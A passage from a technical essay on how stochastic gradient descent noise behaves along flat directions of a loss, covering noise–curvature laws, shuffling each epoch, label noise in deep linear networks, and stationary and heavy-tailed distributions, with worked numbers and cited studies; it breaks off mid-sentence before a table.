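SGD on the absolute error estimates the median of the labels. *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that this form of SGD has a unique stationary distribution when the learning rate is constant. In that distribution, steps up from any grid point to the next are as frequent as steps back down. Inside the flat interval, steps up and down each have probability ½, so neighbouring points are equally likely.

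For η = 0.1 and a start at x = 0.05, the walk visits 20 points from −0.95 to 0.95, each with probability 1/21, and the two points at ±1.05, each with half that probability. The distribution is therefore almost even across the interval, with a root-mean-square distance from the centre of 0.61. (Every step moves x by exactly one grid point, so at any single step x can be on only half of the points. The stationary distribution describes the average over two successive steps.)

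With squared error, the same contradictory labels produce the same noise at the minimum, c = 1, but the loss has a curvature of 1. The plateau formula then gives a root-mean-square distance of 0.23 at η = 0.1 and 0.07 at η = 0.01. Under absolute error, a smaller learning rate slows the walk but doesn't narrow its range, and the root-mean-square distance tends to 0.58, the value for an even spread from −1 to 1. In Wei and colleagues' limit theorem, the distribution shrinks to a Gaussian with a width proportional to √η. That cannot hold under absolute error with these labels, because every point between −1 and 1 is a median.

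The floor is also flat only if +1 and −1 labels are equally common. If 51% of the labels were +1, the loss would fall gently toward x = 1. At η = 0.1, x = 0.95 would be only about twice as likely as x = −0.95. At η = 0.01, it would be about 2,000 times as likely, because the bias in the steps compounds over ten times as many grid points.

### The claim that noise is proportional to curvature

Much of the theory of SGD assumes that C is proportional to H, which would leave exactly flat directions without noise. The usual argument applies when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model assigns to the label. Differentiating twice gives

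Hessian = ∇log p ∇log pᵀ − (∇²p)/p.

The first term is the outer product of the gradient with itself. If the labels are random draws from the model's distribution, the second term averages to the second derivative of the sum of all label probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the term averages to zero. The average Hessian then equals the average outer product of the gradients, called the Fisher information matrix, and C is about H/B.

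Zhu and colleagues extend this identity approximately to training by assuming that the gradient noise dominates the average gradient, the dataset is large and the parameters are close to the true ones. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) reports close agreement with C = H/B in a three-layer network trained on MNIST, for Hessian entries between 10⁻⁴ and 0.5. At η = 0.1, a curvature of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a relaxation time of 50,000 steps, so the test included directions that are nearly flat over a short run, but not much flatter ones.

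The identity breaks down for ordinary training data because the labels are not draws from the model. Each image has one fixed label, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the model's distribution matches the data only if it gives that label a probability of exactly 1. A softmax classifier gets there only with infinite weights. (Mulayoff and Michaeli trained their networks with squared error because, with cross-entropy, an overparameterised network approaches its lowest loss without ever reaching a minimum.)

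For the logistic loss, φ′² is (1 − q)² and φ″ is q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives the correct label. If q = 0.99 on every example, the noise in any direction is about a hundredth of what the identity predicts from the φ″ term.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the Hessian and the noise covariance have different units. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 and the noise covariance by 100, so no single constant of proportionality between them can hold for every scale of the loss. The likelihood argument avoids this problem only because a log-probability has a fixed scale.

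For squared error, the noise covariance C is 1/B times the average of (f − y)²∇f∇fᵀ, up to a small correction for the full gradient. If the errors f − y are unrelated to the gradients ∇f, the average factorises and C ≈ 2LG/B, where L is the loss and G is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. When the errors are small, G is close to H, so the noise is largest in directions of high curvature and shrinks as the loss falls.

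Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this formula a heuristic that has been neither proved nor confirmed empirically for the whole matrix. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) likewise states that it cannot be true in general. Wang and Wu prove, for linear models and some two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, that the sum of the noise over all directions, weighted by curvature, agrees with the formula up to a constant factor. Flat directions contribute almost nothing to this sum. They prove agreement along individual directions only for linear models.

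Part of the heuristic holds even without the factorisation, because under squared error the noise variance along any direction v is at most the largest squared error divided by B, multiplied by vᵀGv. Directions in which G has little or no curvature therefore have little or no noise. A flat direction of H can have noise only if G has curvature there that the φ′∇²f term cancels, as in the model on the circle.

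*Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (2021) adds two objections to treating the covariance of minibatch noise as proportional to the Hessian. The noise vanishes wherever the loss is zero, but the Hessian generally does not. Under fairly general conditions, the Hessian also has negative eigenvalues at points arbitrarily close to a global minimum, and a covariance matrix cannot have negative eigenvalues.

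The assumption is still used. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) studies a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component, and includes a theorem that the noise variance in any direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constants. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a weaker relation, a positive correlation between C and H, for diffusion models, which generate data by reversing a gradual corruption with noise. It also finds this correlation in several layers of a trained model. Schmid and Murray accept C ≈ H/B late in training if the model roughly matches the data, but they computed the noise directly in all their experiments because this condition can fail.

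### Noise and the mean squared Hessian

Zhang and colleagues replace proportionality with a relation that doesn't depend on the type of loss. Swapping one training image for another of the same class changes the activity that enters a given layer. The same change in the layer's output could have come from keeping the first image and slightly altering the layer's weights. The difference between the two images' gradients is therefore roughly the first image's Hessian, h, multiplied by this small alteration of the weights. If the alterations have no preferred direction, averaging the squares gives

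c ≈ constant × mean of |hv|²,

where the mean runs over examples. So C follows the mean of the squared single-example Hessians, while H is the mean of the Hessians themselves.

Two bounds follow when no single example's loss curves downward. The mean of |hv|² is at least the square of the mean vector's length, which is λ² along an eigenvector of H. It is also at most κλ, where κ is the largest curvature of any single example. If the noise follows a power law c ∝ λ^γ, the exponent γ must therefore lie between 1 and 2. (This γ is unrelated to the constant in Ignashin and colleagues' variance formula.)

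To measure the exponent, Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 3, 6 or 10 classes. The networks trained with cross-entropy classified every training image correctly, and those trained with squared error classified more than 95% correctly. They chose one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights in each network, computed the noise and the curvature along the layer's leading Hessian eigenvectors, and fitted a line to the results on logarithmic axes.

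With squared error the exponents ranged from 0.96 to 1.12, so proportionality was a good description. With cross-entropy they ranged from 1.08 to 1.51, and the highest value came from the fully connected network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The bound applies to the approximate formula, so the few values just below 1 don't refute it.

Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to the single-example Hessians, each of which has one dominant eigenvalue. With cross-entropy, the examples with the largest eigenvalues also had the steepest directions that lined up best with the steep directions of the full loss. Squaring the Hessian gives these examples extra weight. When they replaced the dominant eigenvalues with their average, the cross-entropy exponent fell toward 1, while the squared-error results hardly changed. It is an open question why the two losses differ in this way.

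Each layer has its own exponent. In a network with four hidden layers, the exponent decreased toward the output, and the layers together did not follow a single power law. The exponent also changed with batch size and learning rate, but it stayed between 1 and 2.

The fits also leave out the flattest directions. They used 200 to 1,500 eigenvectors, depending on the network, and excluded near-zero eigenvalues because these made the numerical results unstable. The formula is inconclusive at zero curvature. It predicts no noise there at a regular minimum, but the absolute-error model has c = 1 and single-example Hessians that are all zero. The derivation assumes that each example's gradient is small compared with its Hessian multiplied by the size of the weights, which is not true for a loss that is linear in the prediction.

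### What the exponent does to the plateau

Substituting c = kλ^γ, with k a constant, into the approximate plateau variance ηc/(2λ) gives

S∞ ≈ (ηk/2) λ^(γ−1).

With γ = 1, the plateau is equally high in every direction, as Ignashin and colleagues' formula predicts for the steep ones. With γ = 1.5, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature of another has a plateau a tenth as high. If the noise did not depend on curvature (γ = 0), its plateau would be a hundred times as high.

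The difference is larger still for directions that don't reach their plateau during training. Take the earlier settings of η = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, and let the noise variance be 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ in a direction of curvature 1. The root-mean-square distance from the minimum then depends on the noise law as follows:

| Curvature λ | Noise independent of λ | Noise proportional to λ | Noise proportional to λ^1.5 |
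|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10⁻² | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.56 | 0.0006 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

With constant noise, the parameters end up farthest out along the flat directions, while with either of the other laws they barely move there. At the curvature of 10⁻⁶, they end up a thousand times farther out with constant noise than with proportional noise. Measuring how the spread of a trained network's parameters varies with curvature can therefore help distinguish these laws, although other effects can also contribute to the spread.

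The table describes single directions, but a large network has very many flat ones. The squared distances moved along them add up, so a million directions that each move 0.0006 would together move the parameters by 0.6. When noise is proportional to curvature, each flat direction gets little noise, but the total movement along all of them isn't necessarily negligible.

### Label noise in deep linear networks

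Random errors in the targets keep the gradients from vanishing, but do they also add noise in flat directions? *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives the noise exactly for networks that multiply matrices without any nonlinearity. The network learns to imitate a fixed target matrix from fresh random inputs at every step. The target matrix splits into independent input–output patterns, called modes, each with a strength s. The network learns the strong modes first, and its amplitude w in each mode grows from near zero to s.

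Corlouer and colleagues treat SGD as a continuous process and assume that the layers stay balanced and the modes don't mix. For a network with D layers and label noise of variance σ², the diffusion rate of one mode, meaning the rate at which noise spreads out its amplitude, is

(η/B) D² [2(s − w)² + σ²] w^(4(D−1)/D).

The term 2(s − w)² comes from the network's remaining error. Without label noise, the rate rises as the mode starts to grow, peaks at half the final amplitude for two layers and at 60% of it for four, and falls to zero when the mode is fully learned, at w = s. With label noise, the σ² term remains, so a learned mode keeps fluctuating.

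In simulations without label noise, the amplitude of the strongest mode ended up concentrated at its target value. With label noise of variance 0.1, it spread into an approximately Gaussian distribution. The diffusion measured during training also peaked where the formula predicts, even though the trained networks only approximately met the assumptions about balance and mixing.

A learned mode is a curved direction, though, not a flat one. Changing w changes the predictions, and the loss pulls w back to s, which is why the fluctuations have a finite size. Their variance is

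(ησ²/2B) × D s^(2(D−1)/D).

The gradient decomposition gives the same result. At a minimum that fits the noiseless targets exactly, a fresh label error e changes an example's gradient by −e∇f, so the noise covariance C is σ²G/B. Because G equals H there, C is exactly proportional to H. The plateau variance is about ησ²/(2B) in every curved direction of parameter space. Multiplying it by the squared length of the gradient of w, D s^(2(D−1)/D), gives the variance of the mode.

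This proportionality also holds where the curvature is zero. Label errors enter the gradient only through ∇f, which has no component along the exactly flat directions that a linear network's symmetry creates, so label noise pushes the parameters only across the valley. Any movement along the valley floor has to arise because the floor bends and the steps across the valley are finite.

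## Why shuffling the data each epoch limits the spread

The second moment in a noisy flat direction grows steadily only if minibatches are independent, but most training code reshuffles the dataset and goes through it once per epoch. Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, notes that the theory of epoch-based training lags behind that of independent sampling. Movement along flat directions differs greatly between the two kinds of sampling.

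### One epoch with fixed gradients

Suppose the batch size divides the dataset evenly, so an epoch has M = n/B batches, and the examples' gradients along the flat direction don't change as the parameters move. The second assumption holds in the null space at a regular minimum if the losses are quadratic. These gradients sum to zero over the training set, and an epoch uses each of them exactly once, so the M steps cancel. Along the flat direction, the parameters end the epoch where they started, whatever the order of the examples. In the valley whose two examples have slopes a and −a along the floor, an epoch with B = 1 consists of one step of length ηa and an equal step back.

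Partway through an epoch, the steps have not yet cancelled. Each minibatch gradient has variance c. Because the M gradients of an epoch sum to zero, any two of them have covariance −c/(M − 1), by the same argument as for two examples in one minibatch. After k batches, the expected squared distance from the start of the epoch is

η²[kc − k(k − 1)c/(M − 1)] = η²c × k(M − k)/(M − 1).

This rises from zero to about η²cM/4 in the middle of the epoch and falls back to zero at the end. Its average over the epoch is η²c(M + 1)/6, or about η²cM/6. The result follows from a general lemma on sampling without replacement in *Random Reshuffling* (2020), and *A Shadow Sequence Technique for Last-Iterate Convergence Analysis of the Random Reshuffling* (2026) applies that lemma to shuffled SGD. For large M the path resembles a Brownian bridge, a continuous random walk that has to return to its starting point.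 Perko builds a continuous-time model of shuffled SGD from such bridges, but its convergence theorems assume that the loss curves upward in every direction, so they don't apply when some directions are flat.

In the earlier worked example (η = 0.1, B = 32), the root-mean-square distance reached 0.56 after 100,000 steps and kept growing. With shuffling, and with the dataset trimmed to 49,984 examples so that an epoch has exactly 1,562 batches, the distance averages 0.029 and peaks at 0.035 in mid-epoch, even after ten million steps. Quadrupling the batch size now quarters the distance instead of halving it, because larger batches both reduce c and shorten the epoch.

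If the batch size doesn't divide the dataset size and the code skips the last r examples of each shuffled dataset, the noise doesn't fully cancel over an epoch. Each epoch leaves a net displacement with a variance of about η²cr/B, which is less than the variance of a single step, and these displacements accumulate as a random walk. With the original 50,000 examples, r is 16, and the walk's second moment grows about 3,000 times more slowly than under independent sampling.

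### Curvature and momentum

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work out what the same correlations do in directions with curvature, and for SGD with momentum. SGD with momentum keeps a running velocity. Each step multiplies the old velocity by a number β between 0 and 1, subtracts η times the new minibatch gradient, and adds the result to the parameters. Kühn and Rosenow assume a quadratic loss, noise that doesn't depend on the parameters, and a noise covariance C with the same eigenvectors as the Hessian.

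For two steps that are h steps apart, the covariance of their noise is

−C × (M − h)/[M(M − 1)] for h from 1 to M,

and zero for larger h. The factor 1/(M − 1) is the anti-correlation within an epoch, and (M − h)/M is the chance that both steps fall in the same epoch. With 1,000 batches per epoch, no correlation is larger than a thousandth. Added up over all later steps, though, they come to exactly −½, and the earlier steps contribute another −½. Together they cancel the step's own variance.

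Whether this cancellation matters depends on how long a direction retains a displacement. In a steep direction, the restoring force erases each random push within a few steps, before the compensating pushes arrive, so the variance is the same as for independent noise. In a flat direction the pushes stay until later ones cancel them. Kühn and Rosenow find that the change occurs at a crossover curvature of

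λ_cross = 3(1 − β)/(ηM).

When the epoch is much longer than 1/(1 − β) steps and ηλ is small, their variances simplify to

- ηc/[2λ(1 − β)] above the crossover,
- η²cM/[6(1 − β)²] below it.

At β = 0, the first formula is the plateau and the second is η²cM/6, the within-epoch average derived above. Setting the two equal gives the crossover. Momentum only replaces η with η/(1 − β) in both formulas.

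Without momentum, a direction at the crossover has a relaxation time of M/6 steps. Shuffling therefore already limits the spread in directions that relax within a single epoch, and these are far more numerous than the directions that stay unrelaxed for the whole of training. In the numerical example the crossover curvature is 0.019. With the same noise in every direction (c = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴), the root-mean-square distances are:

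| Curvature λ | Independent minibatches, after 100,000 steps | Shuffled each epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10⁻² | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.028 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.56 | 0.029 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.029 |

If C is proportional to H, the variance is constant for curvatures above the crossover and proportional to the curvature below it. The weights then move least along the flattest directions, because there is little noise in those directions and shuffling cancels most of it.

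Lowering the learning rate η raises the crossover, and once every direction lies below it, the variance shrinks as η² instead of η. Ying, Yuan and colleagues had already proved this scaling for losses that curve upward everywhere, in *Stochastic Learning under Random Reshuffling with Constant Step-sizes* (2018). In their logistic regressions, a tenfold smaller learning rate reduced the squared error at the start of each epoch about a hundredfold with 25 examples and about a thousandfold with 1,000. Under the theory of independent sampling, the reduction would be tenfold. The error also oscillated within each epoch and was smallest at the start, as expected from the cancellation.

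### The LeNet experiment

Kühn and Rosenow tested the theory on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters, which they trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, batches of 50 and momentum 0.9. After 100 epochs with a falling learning rate, the network classified every training image correctly and 63% of the test images. They then held the learning rate at 7 × 10⁻⁴ and recorded the parameters for another 20 epochs, or 20,000 steps. They projected the path onto the 5,000 steepest Hessian eigenvectors. (They avoided the principal components of the path itself, which they consider prone to artefacts.)

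The predicted anti-correlation is so small that it was visible only after averaging over all 5,000 directions, but the average matched the formula closely. The crossover curvature was about 0.43, and only 35 directions had higher curvature. The variance of the parameters was roughly constant above the crossover and grew as curvature to the power 1.077 below it. Exact proportionality between C and H would give a power of 1.

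The velocity gives a better check than the distance from 1. Its variance is proportional to c in all but very steep directions, so the exponent Kühn and Rosenow measured for it, 1.066, shows how the noise varied with curvature. Under the flat-direction formula, the parameters' variance should have the same exponent whatever the relation between C and H, and its measured value, 1.077, is very close. The noise exponent is also near the lower end of the range that Zhang and colleagues found for cross-entropy.

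The comparison with independent sampling shows that shuffling is the cause. When Kühn and Rosenow repeated the 20 epochs with independently drawn batches, the anti-correlation disappeared and the velocity variance stayed the same. The parameters' variance was constant over a wider range of curvatures and dropped only in the flattest directions, a drop they attribute to the limited length of the recording. The longest correlation time, which is twice the ratio of the parameters' variance to the velocity variance, was about ten times as long as with shuffling.

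A random walk would give about this factor. Kühn and Rosenow subtracted the average velocity from the path before computing variances, which leaves a walk of T independent steps with a variance of about T/12 times that of one step. At T = 20M, this is ten times the M/6 of shuffled sampling.

Kühn and Rosenow subtracted the average velocity because the network's parameters were still drifting. Over the 20 epochs, the drift was almost a straight line and was substantial compared with the noise. The experiment therefore shows that shuffling limits the fluctuations around a moving centre, but it leaves open how far that centre moves. They warn that over longer periods the drift would stop being linear, and the variance in flat directions could exceed their prediction.

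None of the 5,000 measured directions was exactly flat. The smallest curvature was about 0.005, which corresponds to a relaxation time of about 14 epochs with independent sampling. The theory predicts the largest relative reduction in the remaining 132,000 directions, which were not measured.

Further runs varied the learning rate, momentum and batch size, with five random seeds per setting. The crossover and the maximum correlation time matched the formulas well, even when the batch size didn't divide the dataset evenly, though the deviations were larger than the differences between seeds. The match was looser in ResNet-20, a deeper network with 272,000 parameters, where the exponents fitted over only 400 directions were 0.82 ± 0.10 for the parameters and 0.965 for the velocity.

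Kühn and Rosenow also estimated how the smaller spread affects the loss. A direction with curvature λ and variance S adds ½λS to the expected loss. Over all 5,000 directions, their predicted variances add 62% less loss in total than a variance that was the same at every curvature. They calculated this figure from the theory and did not measure it in training.

### The drift that remains

The steps of an epoch cancel only if the gradients stay the same throughout. In general, each step changes the gradients of the batches still to come. Let gⱼ and Hⱼ be the gradient and Hessian of batch j at a minimum where the epoch starts. Batch k moves the parameters by −ηgₖ, and this changes the gradient of a later batch j by −ηHⱼgₖ. Summing over all such pairs gives the net displacement after one epoch:

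η² Σ Hⱼgₖ (over all pairs with k before j) + terms of order η³.

Every order of the batches is as likely as its reverse, so the average displacement is half the sum over all pairs with k ≠ j. Since the gradients sum to zero, those of all batches other than j add up to −gⱼ. The average is therefore

−(η²/2) Σ Hⱼgⱼ = −(η²/4) ∇ Σ ‖gⱼ‖²,

with both sums over the M batches. This is the result of Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, at a minimum. In their general form, the average path of shuffled SGD follows a modified loss, L + (η/4M) Σ ‖gⱼ‖², and so drifts toward places where the minibatch gradients are smaller. With independent sampling the term is missing, because Hⱼ and gₖ are then independent and their product averages to zero at a minimum.

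The earlier pair of losses, ½λy² + bxy and ½λy² − bxy, shows the drift. At a point x on the valley floor y = 0, their gradients are bx and −bx, both in the y direction. With B = 1, the first step of an epoch moves the parameters a distance ηbx up one side of the valley. There the other example's loss has a slope of ηb²x in the x direction, so the second step reduces x to (1 − η²b²)x, whichever example comes first. At η = 0.1 and b = 1, x shrinks by about 1% per epoch toward the origin, the only point on the floor where both gradients vanish.

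This minimum isn't regular. At a regular minimum, every Hⱼ maps the null space to zero, so the drift along the flat directions vanishes. The drift also vanishes at an interpolating minimum, because every gⱼ is zero. Shuffled SGD therefore drifts along an exactly flat direction only if some examples have nonzero gradients and the examples' individual curvatures cancel in the average.

The order of the batches also causes a random displacement. Smith and colleagues point out that this displacement is of order η² after an epoch, whereas independent sampling gives noise of order η. The random displacements partly cancel from one epoch to the next, while the drift keeps its direction, so the drift tends to dominate over a long run.

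Smith and colleagues' derivation assumes that ηM is small, which they call an extreme approximation. In the numerical example above, ηM is 156. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) assumes only that ηM times the gradient is small, and allows large curvatures. Under this assumption, the drift acts mainly along flat directions and mainly reduces the noise in those directions. Noise in steep directions contributes little, because the restoring force cancels a displacement long before the epoch ends, so it affects few later batches. If flat directions have little noise, the drift along them is slow.

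Beneventano's analysis is local and doesn't identify the minimum that SGD reaches. In an experiment on synthetic data, full-batch gradient descent left a small ReLU network in a poor local minimum. From there, SGD escaped to a global minimum with both kinds of sampling, but shuffled SGD escaped sooner and with smaller oscillations.

*Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) treats the same bias as a key obstacle to analysing shuffled SGD and adds a small calibrated Gaussian perturbation to make the noise easier to handle.

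The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a very small learning rate, and adding the penalty on minibatch gradients to the loss raised its test accuracy. The best penalty strength equaled the best learning rate for ordinary SGD, as the modified loss predicts. When they took 16 smaller steps on each minibatch instead of one, which weakens the drift but leaves the noise unchanged to first order in η, test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. Both results suggest that the drift affects which solution SGD finds, but neither experiment tracked how the parameters moved along flat directions.

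## Whether SGD has a stationary distribution when the loss has flat directions

Along a steep direction, the spread of the parameters levels off, and after a few relaxation times the starting point no longer matters. The parameters of many runs then follow a stationary distribution, which further steps leave unchanged. With flat directions, SGD may have no stationary distribution or infinitely many, and the starting point then matters no matter how long training lasts. Minibatches in this section are drawn independently, except where shuffling is discussed.

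### The classical account

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, give the standard derivation for a constant learning rate. They make four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian, because each minibatch gradient averages many examples.
- The noise covariance C is the same throughout the region that the parameters visit.
- The learning rate is small enough for a continuous-time process to stand in for the discrete steps.
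- The parameters stay in a region where the loss is quadratic, with a Hessian whose eigenvalues are all positive.

The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance Σ solves

ΣH + HΣ = ηC.

This is the plateau equation from the second-moment recursion without the term −ηHΣH, which disappears in continuous time. Mandt and colleagues ran SGD on a linear regression that predicts wine quality, and the measured covariance closely matched the predicted one.

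An exactly flat direction v violates the last assumption. Because Hv = 0, multiplying the equation by vᵀ on the left and v on the right makes the left-hand side zero and the right-hand side ηc. If there is noise along v, c is positive and the equation has no solution. If c is zero, the equation holds for any variance along v.

Mandt and colleagues justify assuming that SGD stays in the quadratic region by arguing that the time it needs to leave typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barriers, but a flat direction has no barrier. They also point out that Σ lacks full rank if C does, and suggest fixing this by adding very weak artificial noise in every direction. Along an exactly flat direction, that noise would cause a random walk.

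### Why the density cannot be normalised

If the noise has the same variance c in every direction, the continuous-time theory gives a stationary density proportional to exp(−L/T), with T = ηc/2. This is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, with T as the temperature. For the loss ½λy², it is a Gaussian with variance ηc/(2λ), the level at which the variance plateaus.

A probability density must integrate to 1. In the straight valley, where the loss is ½λy² for every x, the integral of exp(−L/T) over all y and a stretch of floor of length 2R is 2R√(2πT/λ). This grows in proportion to R, so no constant can normalize exp(−L/T) over the whole infinite floor. Further steps leave an even spread along the floor unchanged, but that spread isn't a probability distribution.

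A loss that rises in every direction can also lack a stationary distribution if it rises too slowly. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* gives the example of a loss that grows like k log(1 + |θ|), for which exp(−L/T) falls only as |θ|^(−k/T). With one parameter, the integral of exp(−L/T) is finite only if k > T. At higher temperatures, runs can escape to infinity even though the loss slopes back toward the minimum everywhere. This doesn't happen if the loss grows at least as fast as some positive power of |θ|.

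### Four cases at zero average curvature

The temperature argument assumes the same noise everywhere. In general, a minibatch has a slope g and a curvature h along the flat direction, and one step takes the displacement z to (1 − ηh)z − ηg. Both g and h average to zero here. The outcome depends on whether they vary between minibatches:

| Slope noise c | Curvature noise Γ | Stationary distributions | Typical run | Second moment |
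|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | infinitely many | stays where it starts | constant |
| positive | zero | none | random walk | grows linearly |
| zero | positive | all probability at z = 0 | approaches z = 0 | grows exponentially |
| positive | positive | one, with heavy tails | settles to a finite spread | grows exponentially |

In the random walk, the probability of being within any fixed distance of the start falls toward zero. A stationary distribution would have to keep that probability constant, so none exists. The decline can be slow. With η = 0.1 and c = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, as in the earlier worked example, the fraction of runs within one unit of the start takes about 20 million steps to fall to a tenth.

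Without noise, every point of the floor is a fixed point, so every probability distribution over the floor is stationary. *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (Chemnitz and Engel, 2025) describes this situation for networks that fit every example exactly, where a run that reaches such a minimiser stays there. Shuffling has a similar effect at a regular minimum with quadratic losses, because the parameters return to the same point on the floor at the end of every epoch.

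### Curvature noise alone

With curvature noise but no slope noise, the distance from z = 0 after t steps is the initial distance multiplied by t random factors |1 − ηh|. The logarithm of this product is a sum, so over a long run it is close to t times the mean of log|1 − ηh|. This mean is called the Lyapunov exponent. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li et al., 2024) proves that the runs converge to z = 0 in probability if and only if this exponent is negative.

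When the average curvature is zero, the exponent is negative as long as no minibatch curvature exceeds 1/η. This is because the factors 1 − ηh average exactly 1, and the mean of the logarithm of a varying positive quantity is always below the logarithm of its mean, which here is 0. For small η the exponent is about −η²Γ/2. At η = 0.1 and Γ = 0.01, a typical displacement shrinks to 37% of its size in 20,000 steps, while the second moment doubles every 6,900 steps because a few runs travel very far. With the same η and Γ, SGD is still attracted to z = 0 when the average curvature there is slightly negative, down to about −0.0005.

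The Lyapunov exponent also determines which fixed points on a valley floor SGD can reach. Chemnitz and Engel compute it in directions across the floor instead of along it. For regression with more parameters than examples and batches of one, they prove that SGD can converge to a minimiser where the exponent is negative but not to one where it is positive.

The model that outputs abx shows how much this criterion can differ from one based on the second moment. Suppose that it has two training examples, with x² = 1 and x² = 3, which it fits exactly whenever ab = 1. With s = a² + b², the curvatures of the two examples across the floor are s and 3s. For B = 1 and a loss linearised around the minimiser:

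- the second moment converges if ηs is below 0.8;
- full-batch gradient descent converges if ηs is below 1;
- the Lyapunov exponent of SGD is negative if ηs is below 4/3.

At step sizes between 1 and 4/3, almost every SGD run that starts close enough converges to a minimiser that repels full-batch gradient descent. This happens because one of the two examples pulls the parameters almost exactly onto the valley floor, which more than offsets the other example's push away from it.

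### Slope noise and curvature noise together

If both kinds of noise are present, each step multiplies the displacement by a random factor and then adds a random push. The theory of such recursions goes back to work by Kesten in 1973, and Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, apply it to SGD. If the Lyapunov exponent is negative, the recursion has a stationary distribution. Under some further technical conditions, the probability of a displacement larger than x falls as x^(−α) for large x. The tail exponent α is the positive number for which the mean of |1 − ηh|^α equals 1. (There must also be no point where every minibatch gradient vanishes, because all runs would then collapse onto it.)

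When the average curvature is zero, the factors 1 − ηh average 1, so α = 1 if they are all positive. The variance is infinite for any α up to 2, and at α = 1 the average distance is also infinite.

If slope and curvature are uncorrelated, the noise variance at z is c + Γz². Since the average force is zero, the stationary density for small steps is proportional to 1/(c + Γz²), which is a Cauchy distribution with tail exponent 1. With c = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ and Γ = 0.01, half of the probability lies within 0.18 of the centre, 11% lies beyond a distance of 1, and 1.1% lies beyond 10.

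For runs that start at z = 0, the root-mean-square distance after 100,000 steps is 26, although at least half of the runs are still within 0.18. A diverging second moment therefore does not by itself rule out a stationary distribution. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) also notes that first and second moments can be poor measures of concentration when tails are heavy, and that models with only additive noise miss this behaviour.

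Two things limit how far this result applies to neural networks. The calculation assumes that single-example losses stay quadratic at distances of 10 or 100 units, where a quadratic approximation around a minimum is unreliable. Also, at a regular minimum, a direction with zero average curvature has zero curvature noise, so SGD either follows a random walk along it or does not move along it.

### Heavy tails where the loss is curved

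Infinite variance can also occur in steep directions. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues analyse linear regression on Gaussian inputs of variance σ² with d input dimensions and fresh data at every step. The variance of the stationary distribution is finite if η is below

2B / [σ²(d + B + 1)].

Above this value, SGD still has a stationary distribution, but with infinite variance, until η reaches a second, higher limit where the Lyapunov exponent reaches zero. For d = 1, the first limit equals the bound in the stability condition η < 2λ/(λ² + Γ) from the second-moment recursion. If σ = 1 and B = 1 as well, the first limit is 0.67 and the second is about 2.42.

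The first limit falls quickly as the dimension d grows. At d = 100, σ = 1 and B = 5 it is 0.094, while full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 2. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues simulated this regression with learning rates from 0.02 to 0.2 and batches of 1 to 20, using 1,600 runs per setting. The estimated tail exponent fell as η rose or B shrank, and dropped below 1 at large η/B. With RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each gradient component by its recent size, most estimates were around 2, the value for a Gaussian.

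They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and take the results as support for extending the theory to deep learning. Thousands of repeated runs would have taken too much computation, so they treated the weights within a layer as independent samples from one distribution. This measures how much the weights within a layer differ from each other, which may not match how much a single weight varies across runs.

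The stationary distribution can have heavy tails only if some minibatches move the parameters outward. Along one direction, this requires a minibatch curvature below 0 or above 2/η. If every minibatch curvature lies strictly between these values, each step shrinks the displacement and then adds a bounded push, so the stationary distribution has no probability beyond some distance.

### Minima flatter than quadratic

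Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026) prove in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* that SGD has a stationary distribution at minima flatter than quadratic, such as that of x⁴. They describe flatness by an exponent m, where the loss near the minimum grows as the m-th power of the distance to it and the restoring force grows as the power m − 1. A quadratic minimum has m = 2.

For a convex loss and a small enough learning rate η, the stationary distribution is unique, and runs from any fixed start converge to it. Each step multiplies the distance between the distributions of two sets of runs by at most 1 − kη^(m−1), where k is a positive constant. As η goes to zero, the spread of the stationary distribution shrinks as η^(1/m). The distribution rescaled by this factor approaches a limit that is Gaussian for m = 2 and generally not Gaussian for larger m.

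In one dimension, the Boltzmann density shows where the exponent comes from. For the loss |z|^m/m it is proportional to exp[−2|z|^m/(mηc)], so typical values of |z|^m are of the order of ηc. With c = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, the root-mean-square distances are:

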